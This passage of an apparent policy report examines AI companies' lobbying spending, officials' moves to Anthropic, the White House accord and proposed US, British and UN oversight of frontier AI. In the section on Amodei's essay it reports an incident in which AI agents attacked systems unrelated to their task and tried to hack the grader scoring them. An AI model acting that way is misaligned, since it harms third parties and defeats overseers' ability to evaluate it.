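Publishing the drafts let lawmakers object to the third one within weeks and gave researchers a record of each concession. That record ends in March 2025, and the public did not see the code again until July. An article in Tech Policy Press reported that in between, leading American companies had private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of the final changes the companies requested. The Commission could have published the text when it gave it to the companies, without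 further delaying the code.

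## Lobbying money and officials hired by AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Governments publish lobbying registers and meeting logs partly to inform outsiders about private contacts, such as the meetings American companies reportedly had about the unpublished EU code. These records show how often companies get access and how much they spend on lobbying, but they omit many of the contacts that matter to AI diplomacy.

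### What registers and logs leave out

In the United States, organisations that lobby the federal government report their spending every quarter, along with the subjects, the lobbyists' names, and the agencies or chambers of Congress they contacted. They do not have to name the officials they met or say what position they took. According to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), Meta's lobbyists worked on AI transparency in the second quarter of 2026, which could mean supporting a disclosure law or trying to weaken one. A company also reports one total for all its subjects, so outsiders cannot tell how much it spent on AI lobbying.

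This system does not cover lobbying of foreign governments. Axios lists OpenAI's lobbying subjects in the same quarter as copyright, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity and privacy, with no summits or international agreements among them.

The EU's Transparency Register collects organisations' own yearly estimates of their lobbying spending and lists the EU policies they monitor. It covers lobbying of EU institutions, so it would not normally reveal papers like the ones Google and Microsoft sent to national governments about the code of practice.

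Britain's logs of ministers' meetings leave out those held by political advisers, which are logged separately. The technology department's log of advisers' meetings for July to September 2024 (DSIT, 2025) has a column only for senior media figures, so a company could have met a minister's adviser without the meeting appearing in either log.

### Spending in Washington and Brussels

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 22 per cent more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60 per cent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

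The largest technology companies spend more, but some have increased their spending very little. Meta spent the most of them in the third quarter of 2026, $5.9 million, up from $5.8 million a year earlier (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). The table compares two earlier quarters, using figures from Axios, including *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and from Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One campaigns to reduce the influence of money in politics.

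| Company | July to September 2025 ($ million) | April to June 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Google | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Microsoft | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Nvidia | 1.9 | 1.25 |
| Anthropic | Just over 1.0 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | Under 1.0 | 1.2 |

Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported that OpenAI spent $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, its highest total until then, so its 2025 figure must be under $1 million.

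Percentages from the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $6.1 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, but figures from Issue One, another watchdog, add up to $4.4 million for the same companies. The totals may differ because the two groups treat fees paid to outside lobbying firms differently. Trends within one group's figures are therefore more reliable than comparisons between groups.

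Both sets of figures show rapid growth in lobbying spending at the newer companies. Anthropic spent $210,000 in its first year of lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*. The article says Anthropic began lobbying in 2023, while Issue One says it began in March 2024. In the second quarter of 2026 alone, Anthropic spent more than nine times its first-year total.

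Lobbying by the wider industry also grew quickly. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reported a finding by the consumer group Public Citizen that 406 lobbyists cited data centres in their filings in 2025, up from 78 in 2023.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated in October 2025 that the digital industry was declaring €151 million a year in Brussels lobbying costs, up from €113 million in 2023. That total covers lobbying on all digital laws, including those on competition and privacy. These spending totals don't include comparable figures for unions, consumer groups or universities, so they show how fast industry lobbying grew but not how much more the industry spent than those groups.

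### Election money and direct access

American companies and executives can also spend on elections, where the sums are much larger. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts if it does not coordinate its spending with candidates. The Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI developers, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-linked super PACs and similar groups before the November 2026 congressional elections. The center, which wants stricter election-finance laws, argues that such spending drowns out the public's concerns.

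Earle (2026) reported in the New York Post article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that Anthropic gave $40 million to one super PAC, Public First Action. That is more than Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together had spent on federal lobbying since the start of 2024. The donation is Anthropic's largest known political expense, but it does not appear in lobbying filings.

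Companies spent this money on opposing sides. Groups linked to Anthropic spent $10 million supporting Alex Bores, a New York state legislator running for Congress. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who benefited from attacks on Bores by Leading the Future, a super PAC linked to OpenAI. Brendan Steinhauser of the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". Anthropic's donations contradict that claim, since the company was asking Congress for new safeguards. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, suspected a commercial motive and argued that companies benefit from regulation that hinders their competitors. Lewis was describing the entry-barrier form of capture, but a motive does not show that capture occurred.

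A company's specific request is better evidence of capture than its total lobbying spending. Issue One reports that Meta tried to add language to the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry immunity from claims about child safety and privacy. That would be an attempt at corrosive capture, and comparing successive drafts could show whether it succeeded. Issue One also notes that the White House appointed the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, to an advisory council on AI. A seat on such a council gives a company access without hiring a lobbyist.

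### British ministers' meetings since 2024

Britain's meeting logs allow a rough count. According to *Revealed*, an investigation by the British newsletter Democracy for Sale, ministers held 90 meetings with executives from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft between July and December 2024, the Labour government's first six months. Senior officials in the technology department and the Cabinet Office met the same companies 47 more times, and ministers met two industry lobby groups, techUK and the Startup Coalition, 24 times.

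The technology department's logs are consistent with this picture but cannot confirm the figure of 90, which appears to include ministers in other departments, such as the chancellor. The logs also omit some names. For 9 July 2024, DSIT (2025) lists separate introductory meetings between the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and Apple, Amazon, Meta and a fourth body, probably Google, whose name is blank. A single entry for 24 October lists Google, Meta and Apple together, which could count as one meeting or three.

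Even an exact count would be a poor measure of contact about advanced AI, because the July meetings covered technology and online safety in general and the figure of 90 excludes OpenAI and Anthropic.

Ministers continued to meet AI companies in 2025. Between 6 and 8 January, Kyle met Anthropic, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and others about the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan (DSIT, 2025). Matt Clifford, who had organised the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan. DSIT (2026), the ministers' log for October to December 2025, has 14 entries that name at least one of the five large companies, and three more with no name where a company's might belong. These entries cover only one department, so they do not show that contact fell after 2024.

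The same log partly shows who else had access. Kanishka Narayan, a minister in the department, met OpenAI about AI regulation and infrastructure. Most of the campaign groups he met came to discuss online safety, although he also met the Center for AI Safety. Liz Kendall, the new technology secretary, met the TUC about AI and jobs. She also met Universal Music, Sony Music and the singer Elton John about AI and copyright, so companies and performers whose interests conflict with those of AI developers had access to her too.

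Senior officials' meetings appear in separate logs. Senior officials in the technology department (DSIT) met Google at least eight times in the last quarter of 2024, more than any other company, according to UKTN's *DSIT officials met with Google, Anthropic to discuss AI in public services*. All these logs appear late. DSIT says it published its ministers' log for January to March 2026 on 3 July. By then, a decision that a company had discussed in January could already be final.

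### What the released papers reveal

Papers that the government released under freedom of information law give more detail than the logs. According to Democracy for Sale, they show that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind met Kyle on 24 July 2024 and agreed to act as a "sense check" from industry on the government's work on AI opportunities, legislation and safety. Labour had come to power less than three weeks earlier, and Kyle's department was still forming its policy. The papers show that a leading developer gained early access to that work, but not what Hassabis advised or whether the government followed his advice.

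In September, an Amazon executive asked Kyle about the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which was investigating Amazon's investment in Anthropic and its position in cloud computing. Kyle said the regulator was independent but that he "would advocate" for the company. Later that month, the CMA dropped the Anthropic case. According to the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments' *Advice Letter* (2025) on a later job at Anthropic, the CMA had concluded that the deal did not qualify as a merger it could review. The CMA continued its cloud inquiry, which eventually recommended considering tougher rules for Amazon and Microsoft. Kyle's reply strongly suggests that he was willing to help Amazon, but the reply and the suspicious timing of the Anthropic decision are weak evidence that he changed the outcome.

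Tech.eu's *Anthropic met UK tech secretary every month in Q1* (2025) reports that Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discussed the Paris summit and the direction of future ones. In one meeting with the company, Kyle also explained the decision to rename the AI Safety Institute. The log entry for Kyle's meeting with Anthropic on 6 January gives only the AI Opportunities Action Plan as its purpose. Britain hosted neither the Paris summit nor the next one, so the conversation could not have settled either agenda. Still, a company could discuss the summits privately with a minister, and the log entry might not mention them.

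Departments can also withhold such papers. When someone asked the technology department (DSIT) for briefings and notes on five of Kyle's 2024 meetings, it released some and withheld parts of others. DSIT's *Response* (2025) cites national security, international relations, commercial interests and the need for a "safe space" to discuss unfinished policy. Some of these reasons are sound, since a company might not describe a weakness in its systems if rivals could read about it. But withholding discussions of unfinished policy hides them while outsiders could still object.

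### Rishi Sunak's posts at Anthropic and Microsoft

As prime minister, Sunak hosted the Bletchley summit and created the AI Safety Institute. He left office in July 2024. In October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, a watchdog that advised former ministers on new jobs, published its decisions on his appointments as a paid part-time senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft.

The committee's main concern was that people could reasonably see Sunak's appointment as giving Anthropic unfair access and influence in government while companies were lobbying heavily over AI regulation. He had also known sensitive information on almost every subject, and some of his policies might have benefited the company. The committee took into account that he had left office 14 months earlier, which made his information less current, and that Anthropic's non-binding agreement with the government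 to explore uses of AI in public services dated from after his time in office.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments did not consider Sunak's job at Anthropic a reward for decisions he had made. The Cabinet Office knew of no decision specific to Anthropic, and the committee found that he had met the company once, at a Downing Street roundtable in May 2023. The committee's *Advice Letter* (2025) on Microsoft reached a similar conclusion. Sunak had supported Microsoft's £2.5 billion investment in Britain, but his government had also introduced a competition law that could restrict the company.

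The two letters differ on one point. The Microsoft letter's list of his meetings with technology companies has an entry for 24 April 2023 that names OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. The entry probably refers to the May meeting and has the wrong date. If it was a separate meeting, the committee missed it when it assessed the Anthropic job.

The committee advised Sunak never to use privileged information from his time in office. For two years after leaving it, he was also not to:

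- lobby the UK government for either company or use his government contacts to help it;
- start any contact with the UK government on either company's behalf;
- advise either company on bids or contracts relating to the government's work;
- advise on anything beyond strategy, economics and geopolitics, or on matters that conflicted with his time as prime minister.

Before the committee set these conditions, Sunak told it he would have no contact with the UK government and would not advise on specific British policies. He described the Anthropic role as similar to an internal think tank and said it drew on his background in finance and technology, not his time in office. He promised to give his pay from both companies to The Richmond Project, a charity he and his wife founded. Donating the money removes much of his personal financial benefit but does not affect what the companies gain from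 his knowledge and reputation.

The two-year restrictions on Sunak expired in July 2026, nine months after the committee published them. The ban on using privileged information continues, and parliamentary rules separately bar MPs from paid lobbying. The lobbying conditions covered only the UK government, so they did not stop Sunak from talking about AI to the other governments he had worked with at the summit.

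### Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic

Clifford's appointment caused a more immediate conflict, because he still held a public post as founding chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research. On 31 July 2026, officials learned that he planned to join Anthropic. He was to be managing director of international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America, according to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*. ARIA was also an Anthropic customer, with a commercial licence.

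Officials agreed in August that Clifford could do both jobs. The science minister, Chris McDonald, later wrote in a letter that Clifford would recuse himself from decisions that could benefit Anthropic, and that further safeguards would prevent the company from gaining an advantage from information he received at ARIA (McDonald, 2026). Anthropic told the news site Sifted that Clifford had no involvement in or sight of ARIA's commercial discussions with the company.

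Anthropic announced the appointment on 2 September. Two days later, Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan, by then the minister for AI. In the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the Anthropic job a "global lobbying role" and the plan to combine it with a post at ARIA a "clear conflict of interest". She asked how the government had assessed the conflict, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal.

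Clifford decided to resign on 6 September and announced it the next day. Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) quoted him as saying he did not want the new job to become "a distraction" from ARIA's work. According to The Next Web, the Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. Nobody alleged that he had acted improperly.

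McDonald replied to Onwurah on 18 September. He had agreed that Clifford would stay until 6 November, under stricter conditions, while the government looked for a successor. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time and had to report to the department every two weeks on how it was using the safeguards. Clifford had to recuse himself from decisions about the wider AI sector that might disproportionately help Anthropic, and could not use his public position to support the company's fundraising or profile. McDonald said he was confident in these measures but asked officials to consider strengthening their procedures. He did not say what kind of conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve.

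The August arrangement had a practical weakness. ARIA funds research in many fields that use AI, so its chair could either recuse himself often or take part in discussions that mattered to his employer. The safeguards also covered ARIA, while Clifford's knowledge of other governments came largely from organising the Bletchley summit, and McDonald's letter mentions no limit on how he could use his contacts from the summit for Anthropic. Three years had passed since then, but many of the officials involved may still work on AI.

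A former Basel Committee chairman helped to found a bank lobby group, and Lall later traced the group's requests through successive drafts of the committee's rules. No comparable record yet exists of what Clifford has asked any government to do.

### Whether future jobs change officials' decisions

These appointments show that AI companies value people who ran Britain's AI diplomacy, but not that Sunak or Clifford made a decision in 2023 to please a future employer. Showing that would require evidence from before the appointments, such as a concession to Anthropic that officials had opposed, or job talks that overlapped with a decision affecting the company. Even a complete list of appointments could miss such favouritism, because an official might favour several possible employers and be hired by none of them.

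Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann examined this possibility among US Patent and Trademark Office examiners in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018). Examiners decide on many applications from many firms, so the researchers could compare how they treated future employers and other firms. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them, and much of this leniency extended to other prospective employers. The effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. Later patents cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests they were of lower quality. This is strong evidence that the prospect of a job can change officials' decisions.

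Other research has found that the prospect of an industry job can also make regulators stricter. Ed deHaan and three colleagues tracked lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, in *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015). Their results mostly supported the idea that lawyers pursue cases vigorously to show their skill to future employers, with some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington. The study of state and federal bank supervisors found no support for the idea that supervisors were lenient because they wanted industry jobs.

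A developer may hire a safety tester who has found serious flaws because that tester is good at the work. A company that hires a minister or summit organiser is more likely to want their contacts and knowledge of how governments make decisions. *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) found that lobbyists who had worked for a US senator lost about 24 per cent of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists still had the same expertise, so clients must have been paying partly for access to the senator.

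These studies suggest that a cooling-off period is most useful for people whose main asset is their contacts. A long ban on industry jobs for testers would do less good and could make it harder for safety institutes to recruit. Neither Sunak nor Clifford made the hundreds of comparable decisions needed for a statistical test like the one on patent examiners. The government could still require senior officials to declare when job talks with a company began, and could publish the date once they accepted a post. Sunak told the watchdog that Anthropic approached him after he had left government and then stopped leading the opposition. The earliest date on the public record for Clifford is 31 July 2026, when officials learned of his plan.

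## Proposals for international rules and independent oversight in 2026

By autumn 2026 the companies whose lobbying had grown fast were also publicly asking for rules. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that AI developers must slow down. He wrote that AI had advanced much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. He also cited what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated their performance.

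Amodei proposed that each leading developer give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Democratic governments would also seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access and asked governments to require the same of its competitors.

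*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development, and a slower pace at the frontier. The essay was published on 30 November, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to a passage quoted on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026).

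OpenAI put more emphasis on international rules led by the United States. In May, Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, suggested a body that could include China and resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In July, Sam Altman proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology "available to nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Countries that wanted American models would then have a reason to accept the forum's standards. The forum would also help American companies sell to those countries.

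In September OpenAI promised to develop industry-led standards with other developers, "with or without government support". It also promised to advocate compatible international methods for measuring AI's abilities and for deciding when development should slow or stop. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company already takes part in two bodies that work on such standards, the American consortium led by NIST and the international standards committee on AI. That committee wrote the management standard that the European Commission found inadequate for the AI Act.

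### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of checks:

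- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

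The signatories later agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), relayed a Semafor report that the internal teams are due on the same day. The board committees and the standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the parties have yet to define which "key areas" the controls must monitor. The auditors could therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

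Each company will choose its own auditor, who may hesitate to displease a client. Listed American companies also hire their own auditors, but the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the audit firms. The accord creates no such inspector. Auditors under the accord report to the company's board, so the public may learn little about what they find.

The accord partly matches what companies had asked for. OpenAI had proposed industry-led standards earlier that month, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish them. But OpenAI had also written that AI-accelerated development "demands more than voluntary commitments", according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), and Amodei had asked governments to make evaluators compulsory. Neither company got a binding rule, and the president had been resisting such rules. KQED's *AI Founders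 Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*, an Associated Press report, describes venture capitalists and start-up founders as delighted with his approach, so the largest developers were not the only businesses with an interest in the result.

### Safety and commercial advantage

*Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) reports that White House adviser David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have argued that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could preserve their lead. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, thought Amodei was sincere but expected the proposals to be "good for his business over the long-term". The columnist Timothy Carney objected to the word "capture", arguing in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* (2026) that large companies need not capture the rules because they are "the father of the regulations".

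Amodei's September essay gives the critics some support. In it, he promised that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He meant to reassure companies, since none wants to slow down alone. But a plan that protects every leading company's position also makes it harder for newcomers to catch up.

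How much harder it becomes to catch up with the leading developer depends on whom a speed limit covers. Suppose the leader's model scores 100 on some measure of ability and a rival's scores 80. If no developer may add more than five points a quarter and both add the maximum, the gap stays at 20. If the limit covers only the leader, which still adds five points a quarter, a rival adding ten catches up in a year. Limiting only the leader protects competition better, but it does less to slow the rival, whose model could soon be just as dangerous.

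The cost of compliance could also favour large companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* points out that well-resourced developers already do everything OpenAI proposes to require. OpenAI asked for "capability-based" rules, which should spare developers of weaker models. However, Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warned that as the field advances, a fixed threshold comes to cover smaller firms, including some that cannot afford to comply. Ball would regulate frontier companies instead of individual models.

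Rules could also remove a cheaper alternative to the leading developers' models. Chinese start-ups made most of the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, and some American businesses use them to save money and avoid depending on those developers. China seems unlikely to join a voluntary slowdown, so Olson expects any serious attempt at control could lead to restrictions on those models. Some opponents of regulation also have a stake in open models, which the chief executives of Nvidia and Microsoft have both embraced.

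Amodei replied that Anthropic has long supported regulation, even when critics accused it of seeking capture, and that it has given up revenue and parts of its lead for its mission. The training delay is the most concrete recent example. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay shows that Anthropic will make some sacrifices, but it is weaker evidence that the company would accept a rule that made it lose its lead.

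Unlike Carney, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, objected that Anthropic's proposal did too little for safety. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, called the November essay a step in the right direction but argued that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. That some critics want stricter rules than the companies do is a reason not to treat every call for a slowdown as a commercial strategy.

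Competition law complicates the companies' plans. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Ball noted that even sharing safety information could break antitrust law if companies did it directly, and suggested passing it through a government or private intermediary. An intermediary could also record what the companies agreed to, which would help outsiders distinguish a safety standard from an agreement not to compete.

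### Three bills in Congress

Companies also influenced the debate in Washington by publishing complete proposals early. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a national framework based on state safety laws, with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as the main federal body. The Institute for Security and Technology observed that the blueprint came out while Washington was searching for a federal approach, in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. Lehane called the strategy "reverse federalism". In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, he describes state laws as the groundwork for a national standard and then for a global framework led by the United States.

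Successive bills have moved somewhat away from what companies wanted. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. The two then backed the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the act aimed to replace a patchwork of state rules with uniform national ones, including audits and incident reports, and to set stricter requirements for larger developers. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revised version.

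Two more proposals had appeared by 4 December: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act by Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that none of the three proposals would override stronger state laws. This goes against OpenAI's 2025 suggestion that a partnership with the government should shield companies from those laws.

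All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. They differ in who would test models and how much the law would require. The table compares them with the two voluntary designs.

| Design | Who would examine developers | What would be compulsory | Closest earlier regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Auditors hired by each company | Nothing | Company audits, without an oversight board |
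| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Outside groups such as METR | Nothing, unless governments require it | Bank examiners, without legal powers |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards | Outside evaluation under the EU code |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Approval before release | Drug approval, with private testers |
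| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Testing before internal use or release, and compliance with government standards | Resident inspectors at nuclear plants |

The SAFE AI Act's evaluators resemble Anthropic's, and Amodei's September essay appeared two months before the bill's sponsors announced their outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Anthropic may have supplied the template for the bill, but the sponsors could also have taken the idea from bank supervision, which Amodei himself cited as a precedent. They also changed who employs the evaluators and made developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, a liability that a company trying to write its own rules would have had little reason to request.

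Ball had proposed nearly the reverse, a plan in which a developer could choose oversight by a government-authorised private body in return for protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Several bodies would compete, with safeguards against a race to the bottom. Competition might produce better tests, but developers would have a reason to pick the most lenient body. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills would face the same problem if developers could choose and pay their own verifiers. A regulator could instead assign verifiers and fund them through a compulsory levy, like the one that funds the audit oversight board, so that they would not depend on a client.

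Finding independent verifiers will be hard. According to Olson, many AI safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, use the companies' models for free in their research, and take money from funders concerned with human extinction. Sceptics in the industry think METR's financial and personal ties to Anthropic disqualify it. Some people with Washington connections were considering founding their own evaluators, which might be independent of the developers but not of the administration.

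Taxpayers would presumably pay government evaluators, who would therefore not depend on fees. The evaluators would still need the kind of knowledge that Britain's institute has recruited from developers to get, and they could adopt the company's view, as some examiners stationed in banks did. The SAFE AI Act would give its powers to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would then police American developers while still opposing foreign rules on them, unless Congress ended its role in opposing those rules.

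Evaluators with access may also be unable to publish everything they find, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's report showed. A government evaluator could give the commerce secretary evidence that a company withholds from the public, and the secretary could block the model. The public would then need a way to check the secretary's decisions, because the administration has kept the terms of its June framework secret.

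The SAFE AI Act would also let the center limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. They see timing as the bill's biggest problem. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start. Companies could lobby over the details in the meantime, as banks did while the Basel Committee worked out how to use their risk models.

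### British and United Nations plans

Britain hopes to have a public body write the technical standards. Chris Elmore, the Foreign Office minister, told an MP on 3 December that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami. Reed and Elmore also say that the prime minister wants international agreement on four "guardrails" and has promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain holds the G20 presidency.

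British taxpayers fund the institute, and its officials will presumably decide what the draft contains, so it is more independent than a standards body in which companies vote. Publishing the details before governments discuss them also lets outsiders object while the text can still change. But the standards would bind nobody until governments adopted them, and the institute still depends on the goodwill of the companies that would have to follow them. Publishing the companies' comments alongside the draft would help show whether that dependence had influenced the text.

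A British standard could also compete with Altman's US-led forum. Telecommunications companies that expected to lose in one standards body could take their proposals to another, and AI developers would have the same option if several international bodies claimed authority over AI standards.

The United Nations has an advisory panel of scientists on AI but no regulator. The General Assembly appoints the members on the secretary-general's recommendation. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, much like the experts who advise governments on ozone. These rules do not exclude employees of AI companies. Their employers' interests could affect this panel more than the ozone panels, because its work includes judging which risks matter. The panel also has no power to demand companies' data, so even members without conflicts can assess only what developers and independent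 researchers disclose.

Independent experts write the International AI Safety Report, which began at Bletchley, and have the final say over its content. Company staff only comment on drafts, so they have less influence than drug companies, which help to write the first drafts of international guidelines. The British government provides the secretariat. The report's weakness, like the UN panel's, is that its writers cannot compel a company to provide evidence.

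### Evidence in public consultations

American agencies usually have to invite public comments before they make a rule, and companies could use those comments to overwhelm officials with technical material. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether companies do this, using 2,664 comments on 40 federal consultations about AI. The study used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited and compared comments of the same length.

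Businesses cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation. Government bodies, universities, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. Trade associations cited more laws and government documents than individual companies did, so companies may leave the formal argument to their associations.

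The researchers also expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other commenters did, but found no reliable difference. About 5 per cent of commenters produced 55 per cent of all self-citations, and this group included 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. However, 64 per cent of the research that businesses cited from their own work had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5 per cent for universities.

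Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for information capture, but their method detects some forms of it better than others. They left out reports attached to comments, which a company could use to overwhelm an agency with information, as Wagner described. They also measured what people submitted, not what officials used. Most important, a company that gains influence by withholding what it knows would leave few citations to count.

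Companies can also supply evidence through people who appear independent. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined a 2024 article in which 17 researchers argued that governments should meet a high standard of evidence before adopting policies that commit them heavily. Five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded AI or data companies, including Databricks and Together.ai.

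These ties do not make the argument wrong, and people without them have made it too. But readers in government might have weighed it differently had they known about the ties. In October 2024 a note was added to the article that several authors had "unlisted affiliations", still without naming the companies.
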